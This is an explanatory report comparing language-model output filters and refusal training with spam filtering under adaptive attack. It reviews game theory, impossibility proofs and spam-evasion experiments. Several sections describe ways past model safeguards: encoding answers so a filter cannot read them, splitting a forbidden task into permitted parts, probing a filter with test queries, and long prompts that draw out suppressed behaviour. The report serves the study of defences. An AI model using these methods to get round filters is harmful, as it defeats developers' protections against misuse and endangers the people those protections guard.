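# Output Filters and Training-Time Controls Against Adaptive Attackers: Evidence from Spam and from Language Models

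## Filtering outputs and training models: the two defences and the comparison with spam

A large language model is a program that writes text in answer to a request. The same model that helps a programmer repair a security hole can help an intruder exploit it, and companies that offer such models to the public try to prevent harmful use in two ways. An output filter is a classifier, a separate program that labels what the model has written as harmless or harmful, usually taking the request into account, and can block it. A training-time control is a change to the model's training data or to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), meant to make the model refuse to give harmful help or be unable to give it. People who want that help adapt to both defences by looking for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help its safeguards should have stopped.

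Spam filters are classifiers too, and spammers have been rewriting their messages to get past them for over twenty years. The comparison has a large flaw, which is that email has no exact counterpart to training-time control. A developer can train the model that writes the output, but an email provider cannot retrain spammers until they lose the wish or the skill to write spam. The closest counterparts are adversarially trained filters and deterrents. Researchers have trained spam classifiers to anticipate spammers' changes, a method similar to training a model against jailbreaks, but this does not change the author of the message. Laws and sending costs do affect the author, but only by changing whether spamming is worth the trouble. The spam record is therefore direct evidence about filters but only indirect evidence about training.

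### The path of one request

Suppose someone asks a hosted model, one that runs on the developer's own computers, for working code to break into widely used software. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published shortly before the release of GPT-6 Astra, lists the layers of defence against such a request: refusals trained into the model, classifiers around it, and detection afterwards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes much the same arrangement for Claude Fable 5.

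The request may first reach an input filter, a classifier that checks it before the model reads it. Stopping a request here takes the least computation, because the model has not yet written anything. But this is also where the least information is available, and a harmful request can look innocent. In one design tested in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026), a classifier read 300 harmful requests, cleared 116 as safe and passed those to the model with no further defence. Those 116 requests accounted for 73% of the successful attacks on that design.

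If the request gets through, the model itself may refuse. Developers teach refusal by rewarding the model for declining harmful requests, using ratings from people or other AI systems. The refusal comes from the same computation that would otherwise have produced the code, not from a separate component. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) calls such training the first line of defence but says it is not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse. The training is improving. In OpenAI's own cybersecurity jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. However, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports its jailbreak tests for the model alone, without the production classifiers, and describes them as measuring only one layer.

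If the model complies, the output filter can inspect the code itself in the answer, even if the request looked innocent. According to an Anthropic help page, the company's service can block an exchange before or after the model starts to answer, and the user can then edit the message and try again or send it to a less capable model.

The last layer is review, which happens after the user has received the answer and so cannot take it back. Staff and automated systems search logs for patterns of misuse that no single exchange reveals, and the developer can then ban the account or fix the weakness, as NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sets out in its catalogue of attacks and defences.

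Adding layers helps less than multiplying their failure rates suggests. If a trained refusal and an output filter each stop nine in ten harmful requests, one in a hundred gets through, but only if the two fail independently. NIST warns that detectors built on language models may fail together with the model they monitor. In the worst case, the filter misses every request the model missed, and one in ten still gets through.

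### Who can change each layer

A filter sits outside the model, so the developer can replace it without changing the weights, and a company that builds a product on someone else's model can add its own filter. Fortune (2025) reported that changing a conventional classifier's policy requires developers to collect new examples of violations and retrain it. A newer kind of classifier reads and applies a written policy, so developers can change a rule by editing the document. OpenAI uses a tool of this type internally and can update its safety policies in production faster than it could by retraining a classifier. But OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can still sort content better, and that the policy-reading kind can use a lot of time and computing power. In an emergency, a defender can start with a simple blocklist, which is cruder than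 either kind of classifier. *AI Cyber League*, a page by AI Village for a security competition, recommends using one to stem malicious traffic during retraining.

Only someone with the weights can change a trained refusal. For a hosted model, the developer has to assemble training examples, run the training, and check that the new version has kept its useful abilities and its resistance to old attacks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes such regression tests of Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without the developer's filter, so any protection the developer still provides has to be in the weights.

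The two defences are not fully separate in practice. OpenAI trained Astra with an adjustable refusal boundary and applies the stricter setting to accounts it considers higher risk. The adjustment depends on that training, but OpenAI can make it for a particular account without retraining the model.

### How a spam filter scores a message

The first spam filters were lists of hand-written rules. Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998), in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, objected that users had to keep retuning such rules as spam changed, and that a rule gives only a yes or a no, without a degree of confidence. They trained a statistical classifier instead. The idea spread only after the programmer Paul Graham published the essay *A Plan for Spam* (2002), in which he recalled spending about six months on rules. Looking for the single word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam and wrongly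 caught 1.2% of his other mail, but the last few per cent of spam were very hard to recognise, and stricter rules blocked more innocent messages. By August 2003 the internet provider AOL had released statistical filters to its customers (Graham, 2003, *So Far, So Good*). Later systems made the statistical score one layer among several. SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, combines it with hand-written rules, lists of known bad senders and fingerprints of known spam. The large mail and social media companies built whole teams for the work.

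The statistical method is called naive Bayes. From a pile of spam and a pile of ham (legitimate mail), the filter counts how often each word turns up in each. The ratio of the two frequencies measures how far the word should move the estimate. Written as odds, the calculation is a multiplication:

odds that the message is spam = prior odds × ratio for word 1 × ratio for word 2 × ratio for word 3 …

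The prior odds are the odds that a message is spam before looking at its words. Graham set them at 1 to 1 because the share of spam in his mail changed from hour to hour. The method is "naive" because multiplying the ratios treats words as independent within spam and within ham, which they are not. It counts words that usually appear together as separate pieces of evidence, so the resulting odds tend to be too extreme.

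In Graham's own mail, "promotion" had a spam probability of 0.99, or odds of 99 to 1, and "enter" had about 0.91, or 9.8 to 1. "Shortest", which appeared mostly in his legitimate mail, had a probability of 0.047, or roughly 1 to 20. A message with these three telling words would have spam odds of 99 × 9.8 ÷ 20, or about 48 to 1, which is a probability of 98%. Graham's filter combined the fifteen most telling words of each message in the same way. It counted every appearance in legitimate mail double, to make blocking real mail less likely.

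Whether 98% is enough to block a message depends on the threshold. Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, give a rule for setting it. If blocking a legitimate message is λ times as bad as letting a spam through, the filter should block a message only when the odds that it is spam exceed λ. Graham's threshold of 0.9 corresponds to λ = 9, so the message above, with odds of 48 to 1, goes to the spam folder. It would reach the inbox under the threshold of 0.999 that Sahami and colleagues used, which corresponds to λ = 999.

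Androutsopoulos and colleagues measured the trade-off on 2,412 messages from a linguistics mailing list mixed with 481 spam messages. They chose the best number of word features for each setting.

| Cost of a blocked legitimate message, in missed spams (λ) | Share of spam caught | Share of blocked messages that were spam |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.78% | 99.49% |
| 9 | 78.41% | 99.47% |
| 999 | 63.05% | 100% |

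Moving from the first row to the last saved about two legitimate emails and let about 95 more spams through. Even so, Androutsopoulos and colleagues thought the strictest setting unsafe. The collection had only 481 spams, so a single false positive, counted as 999 missed spams, would make the filter worse than no filter at all, and the filter avoided that error only at one particular number of features. They concluded that naive Bayes was not viable if the system deleted blocked messages, but was useful if the system returned them to the sender with instructions for resending. The harm from a false positive therefore depends partly on what happens after the block, as it does with a language model whose user can rephrase a blocked request or fall back on a weaker model.

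For dangerous requests, though, the developer may want a low threshold instead. If one missed request did as much harm as 999 wrongly blocked ones, the same rule would set λ at 1/999, and the filter should block any request with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful. Anthropic says it deliberately set Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to block requests that were probably harmless, and made this "safety margin" much larger than in any earlier launch. Results from spam filters tuned to spare legitimate mail do not necessarily apply to a filter tuned this way.

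### Evasion and poisoning

An attacker who knows how the score works can alter the message or interfere with the filter's training. Evasion means changing a message or request so that a fixed classifier or model lets it through. In the example above, the spammer might add the word "describe", which appeared in none of Graham's 4,000 spams and had a spam probability of 0.01. That divides the odds of spam by 99, from 48 to 1 to about 1 to 2, and the filter delivers the spam at any of the thresholds mentioned.

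Spammers have difficulty knowing which word to add. Graham trained his filter on his own mail, where innocent words included the name of the programming language Lisp. In *Better Bayesian Filtering* (2003), he argued that individual filters would make spammers' trial and error painfully slow, since a message that passed one person's filter might fail at the next. A hosted model usually lacks this protection because its users largely face the same classifiers, and an attacker can try variations against them and see which get an answer. Attacks designed or tuned against the particular defence being tested are called adaptive attacks. A defence tested only against a fixed list of old tricks has not really been tested against an attacker who adapts.

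The attacker on a language model has another advantage over the spammer. A spammer must persuade a stranger, so any disguise that makes the sales pitch harder to read also reduces its chance of selling. The person who jailbreaks a model wants the answer and will put up with awkward or incomplete text.

Poisoning means feeding a learning system bad examples so that it learns the wrong rule. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first sends harmless mail made of the same words in another order. A filter that counts single words and retrains on that mail learns to treat the coming advertisement as innocent. Spam padded with ordinary words can also teach a filter to block ordinary mail. Barreno and colleagues class the first result as a failure of integrity, because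 hostile messages get in, and the second as a failure of availability, because legitimate messages are blocked.

Evasion, which includes jailbreaks, happens after training, while poisoning happens during it. Attackers can poison a language model through the web pages and other text it learns from, and a safety classifier through the examples its developers collect. Retraining a filter often on user reports can help it keep up with new spam, as Graham hoped, but each round also gives anyone who can plant examples in the training data a chance to poison the filter.

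### What "does better" means

Comparing the defences requires more than one measure. Two of those used here come from AI Village. Time to bypass is how long attackers need to find a reliable way past a defence, and time to respond is how long the defender needs to notice the bypass and close it. A defence that holds for thirty days and takes two to repair is open for two days in every thirty-two, while one that holds for sixty days and takes thirty to repair is open for a third of the time. According to AI Village, mature teams spend most of their time detecting bypasses rather than building models. Being able to retrain a classifier quickly helps little if the developer learns of the jailbreak months late.

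False positives are the third measure, and they matter a lot because most traffic is harmless. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 95% of those but wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it blocks 95 harmful ones and about 1,000 harmless ones. Training a model to refuse harmful requests also produces false positives when the model refuses legitimate questions.

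The fourth is running cost. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* points out that classifiers that read text can add considerable delay and computing expense. They add these to every request they check, whereas a trained refusal adds little expense per request. Most of its expense comes from the training run and the testing that follows.

The last measure is the harm done by one failure, and spam is a poor guide to it. A reader can usually delete a missed spam in a second or so, which is why spam filters can miss a few without doing much harm. A jailbreak may yield only one answer that was available elsewhere. But if it is a universal jailbreak, one technique that works across a whole class of forbidden requests, and the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems, a bypass that stays open for one day could do more damage than years of false positives.

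## Theory of classifiers facing opponents who adapt

A filter that counts words learns from old mail and works well as long as new mail looks similar, so spammers change their messages to look different. Since 2004, computer scientists have used game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on other people's decisions, to work out how such contests should go. More recently, researchers have applied similar reasoning to language models and proved limits on what filters and training can do.

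### The spammer and the filter as players in a game

In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) assigned gains and losses to each side. The filter's owner gains from correct verdicts and loses from wrong ones, most of all when the filter blocks legitimate mail. The spammer gains when a spam gets through, but every change made to it costs money or weakens the sales pitch.

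For each spam that the filter would block, the spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that brings the score under the threshold. The spammer makes those changes if they cost less than a delivered spam is worth, and otherwise sends the spam unchanged.

The filter's best reply reverses this calculation. To judge a message, it adds up the probabilities of all the original spams that a sensible spammer would have turned into that message. If a spammer would have disguised a message before sending it, the filter no longer counts the undisguised version as likely spam. The probabilities for legitimate mail do not change, because the spammer cannot alter other people's messages.

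Suppose a spammer gains 20 units from each delivered spam and loses 1 unit for each word added. The filter blocks a message when the odds that it is spam exceed 9 to 1. Some messages contain only a sales offer, and others contain the same offer plus two innocent words.

| | Plain offer | Offer with two added words |
|---|---|---|
| Before the spammer adapts | 960 spam, 20 legitimate (48 to 1): blocked | 10 spam, 30 legitimate (1 to 3): delivered |
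| After the spammer adapts and the filter replies | 0 spam, 20 legitimate: delivered | 970 spam, 30 legitimate (32 to 1): blocked |

The spammer pays 2 units to add the words and earns 20, so all 960 blocked spams move to the second column. They all get through until the filter adapts. It then blocks the padded offers and delivers the plain ones, so the spammer's best move is to remove the words again.

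This adaptation differs from ordinary drift in the data. Spam for watches may increase before Christmas whatever the filter does, and a filter retrained on last week's mail will then be roughly right about this week's. In the example, retraining on last week's mail is what makes the plain offer safe to send. Dalvi and colleagues noted that methods built for drift allow the source of the data to change over time, but not in response to the classifier. A good score on past mail is therefore weak evidence about future mail, because spammers stop sending the kinds of mail that the filter catches.

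Dalvi and colleagues tested the game on the mailing-list collection that Androutsopoulos and colleagues had used, which contains 481 spams. When blocking a legitimate message was weighted ten times as heavily as missing a spam, an ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 spams. Once the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the filter missed all 481. A filter designed to anticipate the additions missed 93. It also blocked no legitimate messages, while the ordinary filter had blocked two. Spammers would now disguise their messages, so mail that looked like undisguised spam was probably legitimate. The recovery was less complete when the spammer replaced words with synonyms, with the ordinary filter missing 408 spams and the anticipating filter missing 164.

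These results overstate the filter's strength, because it was given the spammer's exact costs and the spammer planned as if facing an ordinary filter. When both sides kept adapting, the anticipating filter still did much better than the ordinary one, but its performance alternated between two levels without settling, for the same reason as in the small example. Once spammers had used certain words as padding, the filter began to count those words as evidence of spam, so spammers dropped them. The words then became weaker evidence of spam, and spammers could use them again.

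### Learning a filter's weak points from its verdicts

Real spammers seldom have a copy of the filter. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how much an attacker could learn just by sending messages and seeing which ones the filter blocked. The attacker starts with one blocked message and one delivered message, and looks for the message closest to the ideal sales pitch that the filter will still deliver. Finding it requires much less knowledge of the filter than reproducing the filter in full would.

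Their results cover linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each feature and compare the total with a threshold. Naive Bayes is one of these once its ratios are written as logarithms. If the features are continuous quantities, an attacker can get as close as desired to the successful disguise that harms the message least, and the number of test messages needed grows only polynomially with the number of features. If each feature is a word that is either present or absent, even finding out whether a given word matters can be extremely hard. But when every change harms the message equally, the attacker can still find a disguise that uses at most twice the minimum number of changes. The attacker starts from the delivered message and repeatedly undoes a change, or replaces two changes with one, as long as the result still gets through.

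Lowd and Meek tested this attack on filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. Choosing from 1,000 common English words, the simulated attacker needed a median of 25,000 test messages against naive Bayes and 10,000 against maximum entropy, another linear method. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the medians rose to 261,000 and 119,000. More than half of the disguises changed at most 17% more words than the minimum needed. The medians exclude runs in which the attacker never found a starting point, which were 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% against maximum entropy. But Lowd and Meek had designed their method to be easy to analyse, and expected an attacker who knew about spam to need far fewer messages.

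Limiting feedback can therefore make an attack more expensive. If a mail provider closed every test account after 100 messages, an attack that needed 25,000 messages would take 250 accounts, and whether that deterred anyone would depend on the price of an account. The developer of a hosted language model cannot hide from users whether a request was blocked, but can still act against accounts with many blocked requests.

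Making the filter more complicated does not solve the problem either. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, proved that if a defender can efficiently learn a classifier from examples, an attacker can efficiently learn a close copy of it. The attacker can use the filter's verdicts as labelled examples, and the defender has already shown that this kind of rule can be learned efficiently. The attacker must know what kind of rule it is and see enough verdicts. The theorem defines a close copy by its accuracy on typical traffic, so a copy that agrees with the filter on 99.9% of ordinary messages may still be wrong about the rare ones that matter to an attacker.

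Vorobeychik and Li also considered switching at random between two filters. If the two disagree on 10% of messages and each handles half the traffic, the attacker's best copy of the combined filter is wrong 5% of the time. But two accurate filters rarely disagree, so the protection is greatest when at least one of them is poor. In most of their models, the defender did best either by using both filters equally, which suited targeted attacks, or by always using the better one, which suited indiscriminate attacks such as mass spam.

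### Who moves first, and where the moves stop

In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a move and the other sees it before replying, so the leader can choose a move by predicting the reply. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, by Brückner and Scheffer, makes the filter the leader because a spammer can take an existing filter into account when writing a message. *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, by Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010), makes the spammer the leader because the provider retunes the filter after seeing new spam. In practice, both orders occur at different points in the same contest.

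Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues asked whether the contest could reach an equilibrium, a state in which neither side gains by changing its behavior again. They described malicious software that sends spam from other people's computers, and a detector that flags computers that send too many emails. The attacker can send fewer emails to stay under the limit, and the defender can lower the limit in response. But an attacker who sends almost no emails earns almost nothing, and a defender who sets the limit too low flags many innocent computers. At some volume of email, both sides do best by making no further changes.

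The small example also has such an equilibrium if 200 legitimate messages, instead of 30, contain the offer with the two added words. The odds after the spammer adapts are then 970 to 200, or about 5 to 1, and the filter should let these messages through. The spammer earns 18 units on each spam message. Removing the added words would save 2 units, but the filter would then go back to blocking plain offers, so a spammer who looks ahead keeps them. At this equilibrium, nearly all the spam reaches the inbox. An equilibrium is useful to a defender only if its error rate is tolerable. If it is not, Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues recommend changing the game by measuring something new or by making the existing features harder to fake.

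In their simulations, the best classifier misjudged only 0.22% of cases when it measured one feature and attackers used no disguise. When disguise carried no penalty, even a classifier retuned against it let through a significant share of the bad cases. As the penalty rose, the attacker's gain at equilibrium fell close to zero, and beyond a certain point further increases made little difference. A feature that separates spam from legitimate mail very well today may therefore be less useful in the long run than a weaker one that spammers cannot easily change.

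A defender who moves first needs to choose the filter that will perform best after attackers adapt to it. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, computed such filters exactly for some linear classifiers. They also gave a faster method for any classifier, which trains it, calculates how attackers would evade it, adds those evasions to the training data, and repeats. If the process converges, it minimises an upper limit on the losses that attackers can cause in the training data. They regarded retraining on new mail alone as a weak defence, because evasion is quick and people must label many new messages. Their alternative requires a model of how attackers behave, but it tolerated some errors in that model in their experiments.

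Researchers have since trained language models in much the same way, with one model writing attacks and another learning to answer them safely. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) proves that if the two reach a Nash equilibrium, in which neither can gain by changing strategy alone, the defending model will answer any prompt safely. *MAGIC* (2026) argues that this holds only on average, so individual answers could still be unsafe, and gives a theorem that covers each answer separately, for a game in which the players take turns. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) finds a single equilibrium in an idealised setting where the model's behaviour can be adjusted separately for every prompt. Real training adjusts weights shared across prompts and may stop well short of any equilibrium. In *Chasing Moving Targets*,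 "safe" also means only that a scoring model gave the answer a score of at least zero. The guarantee therefore depends on another classifier and does not cover attacks that produce unsafe answers which that classifier scores as safe.

### Limits proved for filters

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, asked whether a filter that judges outputs by their meaning could ever be perfect. One of their arguments uses Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it will behave in a certain way. A filter that blocked all malicious programs and passed all others would have to do this. They acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real systems, where outputs and memory are finite, but they point to the long struggle to detect malware as evidence that the practical problem is hard too.

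They therefore added a result for outputs of limited length. It assumes that the model can encode its answer in any reversible code on request, and that the user may know a code the filter cannot decode. Any innocent-looking text could then be an encoded harmful answer, so a filter that must never pass one has to block everything. These assumptions are strong. Models make mistakes when they follow complicated instructions, although giving them tools reduces those mistakes, and no real user knows every possible code. The proof also covers only filters that check outputs alone. A filter that also checks the request may detect that the user asked for an encoded answer, and a developer can choose to block text that the filter cannot interpret, though this produces more false positives.

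Glukhov and colleagues also point out that a user can get around these defenses without codes, by splitting a forbidden task into permitted parts, asking for them separately and combining the answers. Neither a filter that checks one answer at a time nor a model trained to refuse forbidden requests would stop this, because each part is permitted on its own. Glukhov and colleagues suggest borrowing from computer security, where defenders control who has access and monitor what users do.

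Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) showed in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that if a model can produce any text at all, a perfect filter, one that blocks everything forbidden and passes everything permitted, is possible only if some algorithm can always decide whether a text breaks the rules. A list of banned phrases meets this condition, but a ban on every program that would ever perform a harmful action does not. Any filter enforcing that ban will make infinitely many mistakes. These mistakes might all involve texts that almost never occur, so the proof sets no minimum for the average error rate. For outputs up to a fixed length, a perfect filter always exists in principle, though no general method can construct it for every length.

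Amer and colleagues also found a case where perfect enforcement is feasible. If the rule forbids certain actions, and a monitor can observe and stop every action of a running program, the monitor can block exactly the forbidden actions without predicting what the program will do. This helps with AI systems that act through software the developer controls, but not when the harm comes from text that a person reads and uses elsewhere.

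In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that there are language models for which no input filter that runs much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, problems that are quick to set but take a known amount of computing time to solve. It also uses a specially constructed model, whose behaviour the researchers call contrived. They reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone used them, and give the example of a 2016 attack on the Ethereum blockchain that took more than $60 million. This history is a reason for caution, but it does not establish that any model now in use has the property.

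The theorem does not apply to a filter as capable as the model, since such a filter could do the same computation and determine what the prompt leads to. Ball and colleagues answer that this filter would take about as much computation to run as the model and that its owner would also have to make it safe, so the owner might as well use it in place of the model. This objection has less force if the filter only has to label answers, because a system that can be trusted to do that need not be good at writing them. The theorem also does not cover filters with access to the model's internal computations, such as the small classifiers called probes.

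Ball and colleagues accept that output filters are easy to build if harm is easy to recognise in an answer. They prove a limit only for cases where harm is hard to judge, such as a business plan whose bad effects appear long after someone carries it out. In those cases, even a filter with more computing power than the model can fail. The proof again relies on a constructed model and a standard of harm constructed to go with it. A request for working attack code is usually closer to the easy case, though code with both defensive and offensive uses may not be.

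### A limit proved for training

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied training that makes a bad behaviour rare without removing it. They treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part, whose initial weight is α. A prompt can change these weights in the same way that words change a spam filter's estimate. Each sentence that fits the bad part better multiplies the odds in its favour, on average by at least e^β, where β measures how easily the two parts can be told apart. After n such sentences the odds are roughly:

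odds of the bad part = α × e^(βn)

However small α is, enough sentences will make the bad part dominate. The theorem guarantees a prompt of length (1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) that brings the model's average behaviour within ε of the bad part's. Because this length depends on the logarithm of α, making the behaviour much rarer lengthens the prompt only slightly. If α is one in 100 million and β is 5, both within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for models in Meta's Llama family, the bad part reaches even odds after about 3.7 sentences. If further training makes the behaviour a thousand times rarer, the attacker needs only about 1.4 more sentences.

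In an experiment with a version of Llama 2 trained to be helpful and harmless, the behaviour changed after about three sentences, close to the predicted length. Wolf and colleagues also found that β was about five times larger in that model than in the version without such training. They conjecture that alignment training may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out. The evidence is limited because they tested personality traits and political opinions rather than dangerous technical help, and because they had to approximate the bad part of the model by training a separate copy to behave badly.

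The theorem assumes that the bad part stays bad whatever the prompt, and that the two parts remain distinguishable as the prompt gets longer. It does not apply if α is zero. A model that never learned how to make a weapon has no hidden part that can explain it, so the theorem can apply to training that teaches refusal but not to training that completely removes the knowledge. Wolf and colleagues note that limiting prompt length could also protect a model, in theory.

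They also proved that sampling several answers and keeping the best-behaved one does not solve the problem. When β is 5, choosing from 100 answers lengthens the attacker's prompt by less than one sentence. This procedure always returns an answer, so the theorem does not cover an output filter that can withhold all of them.

### Moving defences, costs and delays

None of these proofs covers a model that has both refusal training and an output filter. Wolf and colleagues show that a prompt can bring out bad behaviour, but the answer would still have to pass the filter. The proofs about filters' limits assume that the model will produce the harmful answer. No theorem establishes how often the two defences fail on the same requests.

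A theorem that rules out every filter of a certain kind still applies after a filter of that kind is retrained. But Lowd and Meek's attacker learns the weak points of one particular filter, and they left open whether that knowledge would be useful after retraining. If the provider changes the filter before the attacker has sent 25,000 test messages, some of the early answers may be out of date. A jailbreak that works on one version of a model may likewise fail on the next. Under Wolf and colleagues' assumptions, another jailbreak is guaranteed to exist, but the attacker still has to find it.

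These games don't model how long each turn takes, so they don't show whether an attacker has time to profit. In the small example, the spammer earns 18 units on each of 960 messages, or 17,280 units for every batch sent before the filter replies. If the filter replies after fifty batches instead of one, the spammer earns 864,000 units. The payoffs are just as uncertain, because Dalvi and colleagues chose the value of 20 units for a delivered spam themselves, and changing that number changes how much disguise is worth adding.

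Amer and colleagues calculate the minimum expected loss per use of a model by multiplying the share of uses that are hostile, the chance that a hostile user gets a forbidden answer past the filter, and the smallest loss that such an answer causes. If one use in 10,000 is hostile and one hostile attempt in 20 succeeds, the expected loss per use is at least 1/200,000 of that smallest loss. Amer and colleagues assume these quantities rather than derive them. Measuring them, and how long each side takes to make its next move, requires experiments and records of actual attacks.

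## Experiments on evading statistical spam filters

In the mid-2000s, spam filter companies disagreed about whether spammers could beat a statistical filter by padding their messages with innocent words. Postini and Cloudmark, whose products worked in other ways, said they could. Process Software, which sold a Bayesian filter, said such tricks had little if any success. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, John Graham-Cumming noticed that each company's opinion suited its product, and turned to the published experiments instead. His title uses "poisoning" loosely, since most of the attacks he reviewed were evasion.

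### Random words, and words chosen with feedback

In 2004, Graham-Cumming attacked POPFile, a filter he had written that learns from a single user's mail. He first added random words to a short spam message. Only 0.04% of the modified messages got through.

He then gave the attacker feedback through a web bug in each test message, a remote image that shows the sender when someone has opened the message. The attacker used this feedback to train a second Bayesian filter, which learned which added words appeared in the messages that got through. After sending 10,000 messages to one user, Graham-Cumming had a small set of words that would get a spam message past the user's filter.

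Graham-Cumming's filter treated "Berkshire" and "Marriott" as signs of legitimate mail. In the mailing-list thread *spam classification breaker*, Tim Peters (2004) guessed that Graham-Cumming had once attended a conference in Berkshire and stayed at a Marriott. Peters's filter did not treat either word as a sign of legitimate mail, which fits Paul Graham's argument for individual filters.

The search also fails if the recipient's mail program doesn't load remote images. In *POPFile vs. POPFile*, Jeff Atwood welcomed a Windows XP update that made Outlook Express block images from senders outside the user's address book. Microsoft said the change was meant to stop spammers from confirming that an address was active, but it also cut off the feedback this attack needed.

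Even when images are blocked, an attacker can find some words that a filter treats as legitimate. In the same thread, Graham-Cumming (2004) reported that he had also collected uncommon words that appeared near his email address on the web, and that about 40% of them were "pure ham" to his filter. This worked less well than the feedback attack, but it was practical and required no test messages. Peters described a trick that takes even less effort, which he had occasionally seen spammers use. The spammer sends the advertisement as a reply to something the recipient posted on a public mailing list and includes the original text. The filter would probably deliver it, but Peters expected the recipient to be too annoyed to buy anything.

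### The same padding against two filters

In 2004, Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, tested padding on two filters, SpamBayes and CRM114. They trained both on 3,000 spam and 3,000 legitimate messages from public collections. Their test spam was a two-line advertisement for a spyware remover, which both filters caught. They added between 10 and 400 words to it, first random dictionary words and then common English words, and made 1,000 versions at each length.

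CRM114 caught every version. SpamBayes, which can also label a message "unsure", gave that label to about 984 of the 1,000 messages when 50 common words were added, and classified 943 as legitimate when 100 were added. Dictionary words were less effective, but with 400 of them added, SpamBayes classified 858 messages as legitimate. The dictionary-word result contradicted Graham-Cumming's result with random words, and Wittel and Wu could only suggest that the training mail or the scoring methods differed.

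They also added the original, unpadded advertisement to SpamBayes's training data, but not the padded versions. SpamBayes then accepted 735 of the messages padded with 100 common words, down from 943, but it still accepted all 1,000 messages padded with 200.

Graham-Cumming reported a criticism of the whole test, that the emails had minimal headers. Most Bayesian filters rely heavily on the sender, the route and other header details, so SpamBayes lacked much of the evidence it normally uses. The test also used only one advertisement. The results show that a padding attack can work on one filter and fail completely on another, but not how often either filter would fail on ordinary spam.

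### Good words against filters trained on Hotmail

Lowd and Meek reported the largest of the early experiments in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005). They looked for lists of good words that a spammer could add to any message, whereas in *Adversarial Learning* they looked for the best way to disguise a single message.

Lowd and Meek used data from Hotmail users who had volunteered to label their mail. They trained on 500,000 messages from before May 2004 and tested on 10,000 that different users received in the first eight days of that month. The same filters served all users and had about 290,000 features, which included header information as well as words. Lowd and Meek set the filters to block 10% of legitimate mail. That rate is very high, though part of it came from users mislabelling messages.

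They again compared naive Bayes with maximum entropy, which sets all the word weights together, rather than one at a time, to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. When nobody was attacking, maximum entropy missed 31% fewer spams, but it relied more on individual words. The feature that most strongly indicated legitimate mail supplied 63% of the weight needed to get a typical blocked spam through the maximum entropy filter, compared with 13% for naive Bayes.

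Lowd and Meek first tried attacks without feedback. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because many spammers were already using them. Common English words worked, but a typical spam needed roughly 850 to 2,100 of them. Words that were common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked best, and anyone could identify them from public text.

An attacker with access to the filter could do better by sending test messages. Lowd and Meek started from a message that the filter only just blocked and added one dictionary word at a time. They counted a word as good if adding it got the message delivered. A longer version of the attack ranked the good words to find the strongest. The table gives the number of added words needed to get half of the blocked spam through, with the number of test messages in brackets.

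| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Words chosen from public text | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found by testing | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Strongest good words found by testing | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Some feedback helped the attacker much more than extra effort did. Against the maximum entropy filter, the first 4,262 test messages reduced the padding needed from 149 words to 20, and about 65,000 more reduced it by only another 11. Without feedback, adding more random words was counterproductive.

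But an attacker with no feedback could still get half of the blocked spam through by adding 150 words or fewer. The attacker would need some luck in choosing a source of words, because news articles were the best source against naive Bayes and the worst against maximum entropy, where the number of words needed rose from 149 to 735.

Graham-Cumming concluded that preventing feedback defeats the testing attacks "trivially". This is true of a filter on someone's own computer, if the mail program loads no images and sends no rejection notices. Preventing feedback is much harder for a public email service, where a spammer can open an account and look in the inbox, and a hosted language model has the same problem.

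Lowd and Meek considered making the filter's verdicts inconsistent, so that a test message would sometimes produce the wrong answer. They rejected the idea because an attacker could repeat each test and average the results, and because the deliberate errors would also affect ordinary users.

### Retraining the filter

Frequent retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. They split their test messages into two halves and added words from a list of 1,000 good words to each spam message in the first half until it got through. If 100 words were not enough, they left the message unchanged. They then added this half to the training data, counting each message several times so that the 500,000 older messages would not outweigh the new ones, and tested the retrained filters on the second half.

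Before retraining, adding the first good words found to spam reduced the amount that naive Bayes blocked by 63%, and adding the strongest good words reduced it by 87%. For maximum entropy, the reduction was more than 99% in both cases. After retraining, both filters blocked about as much padded spam as they had blocked ordinary spam before the attack, with results ranging from 0.15% less to 1.38% more.

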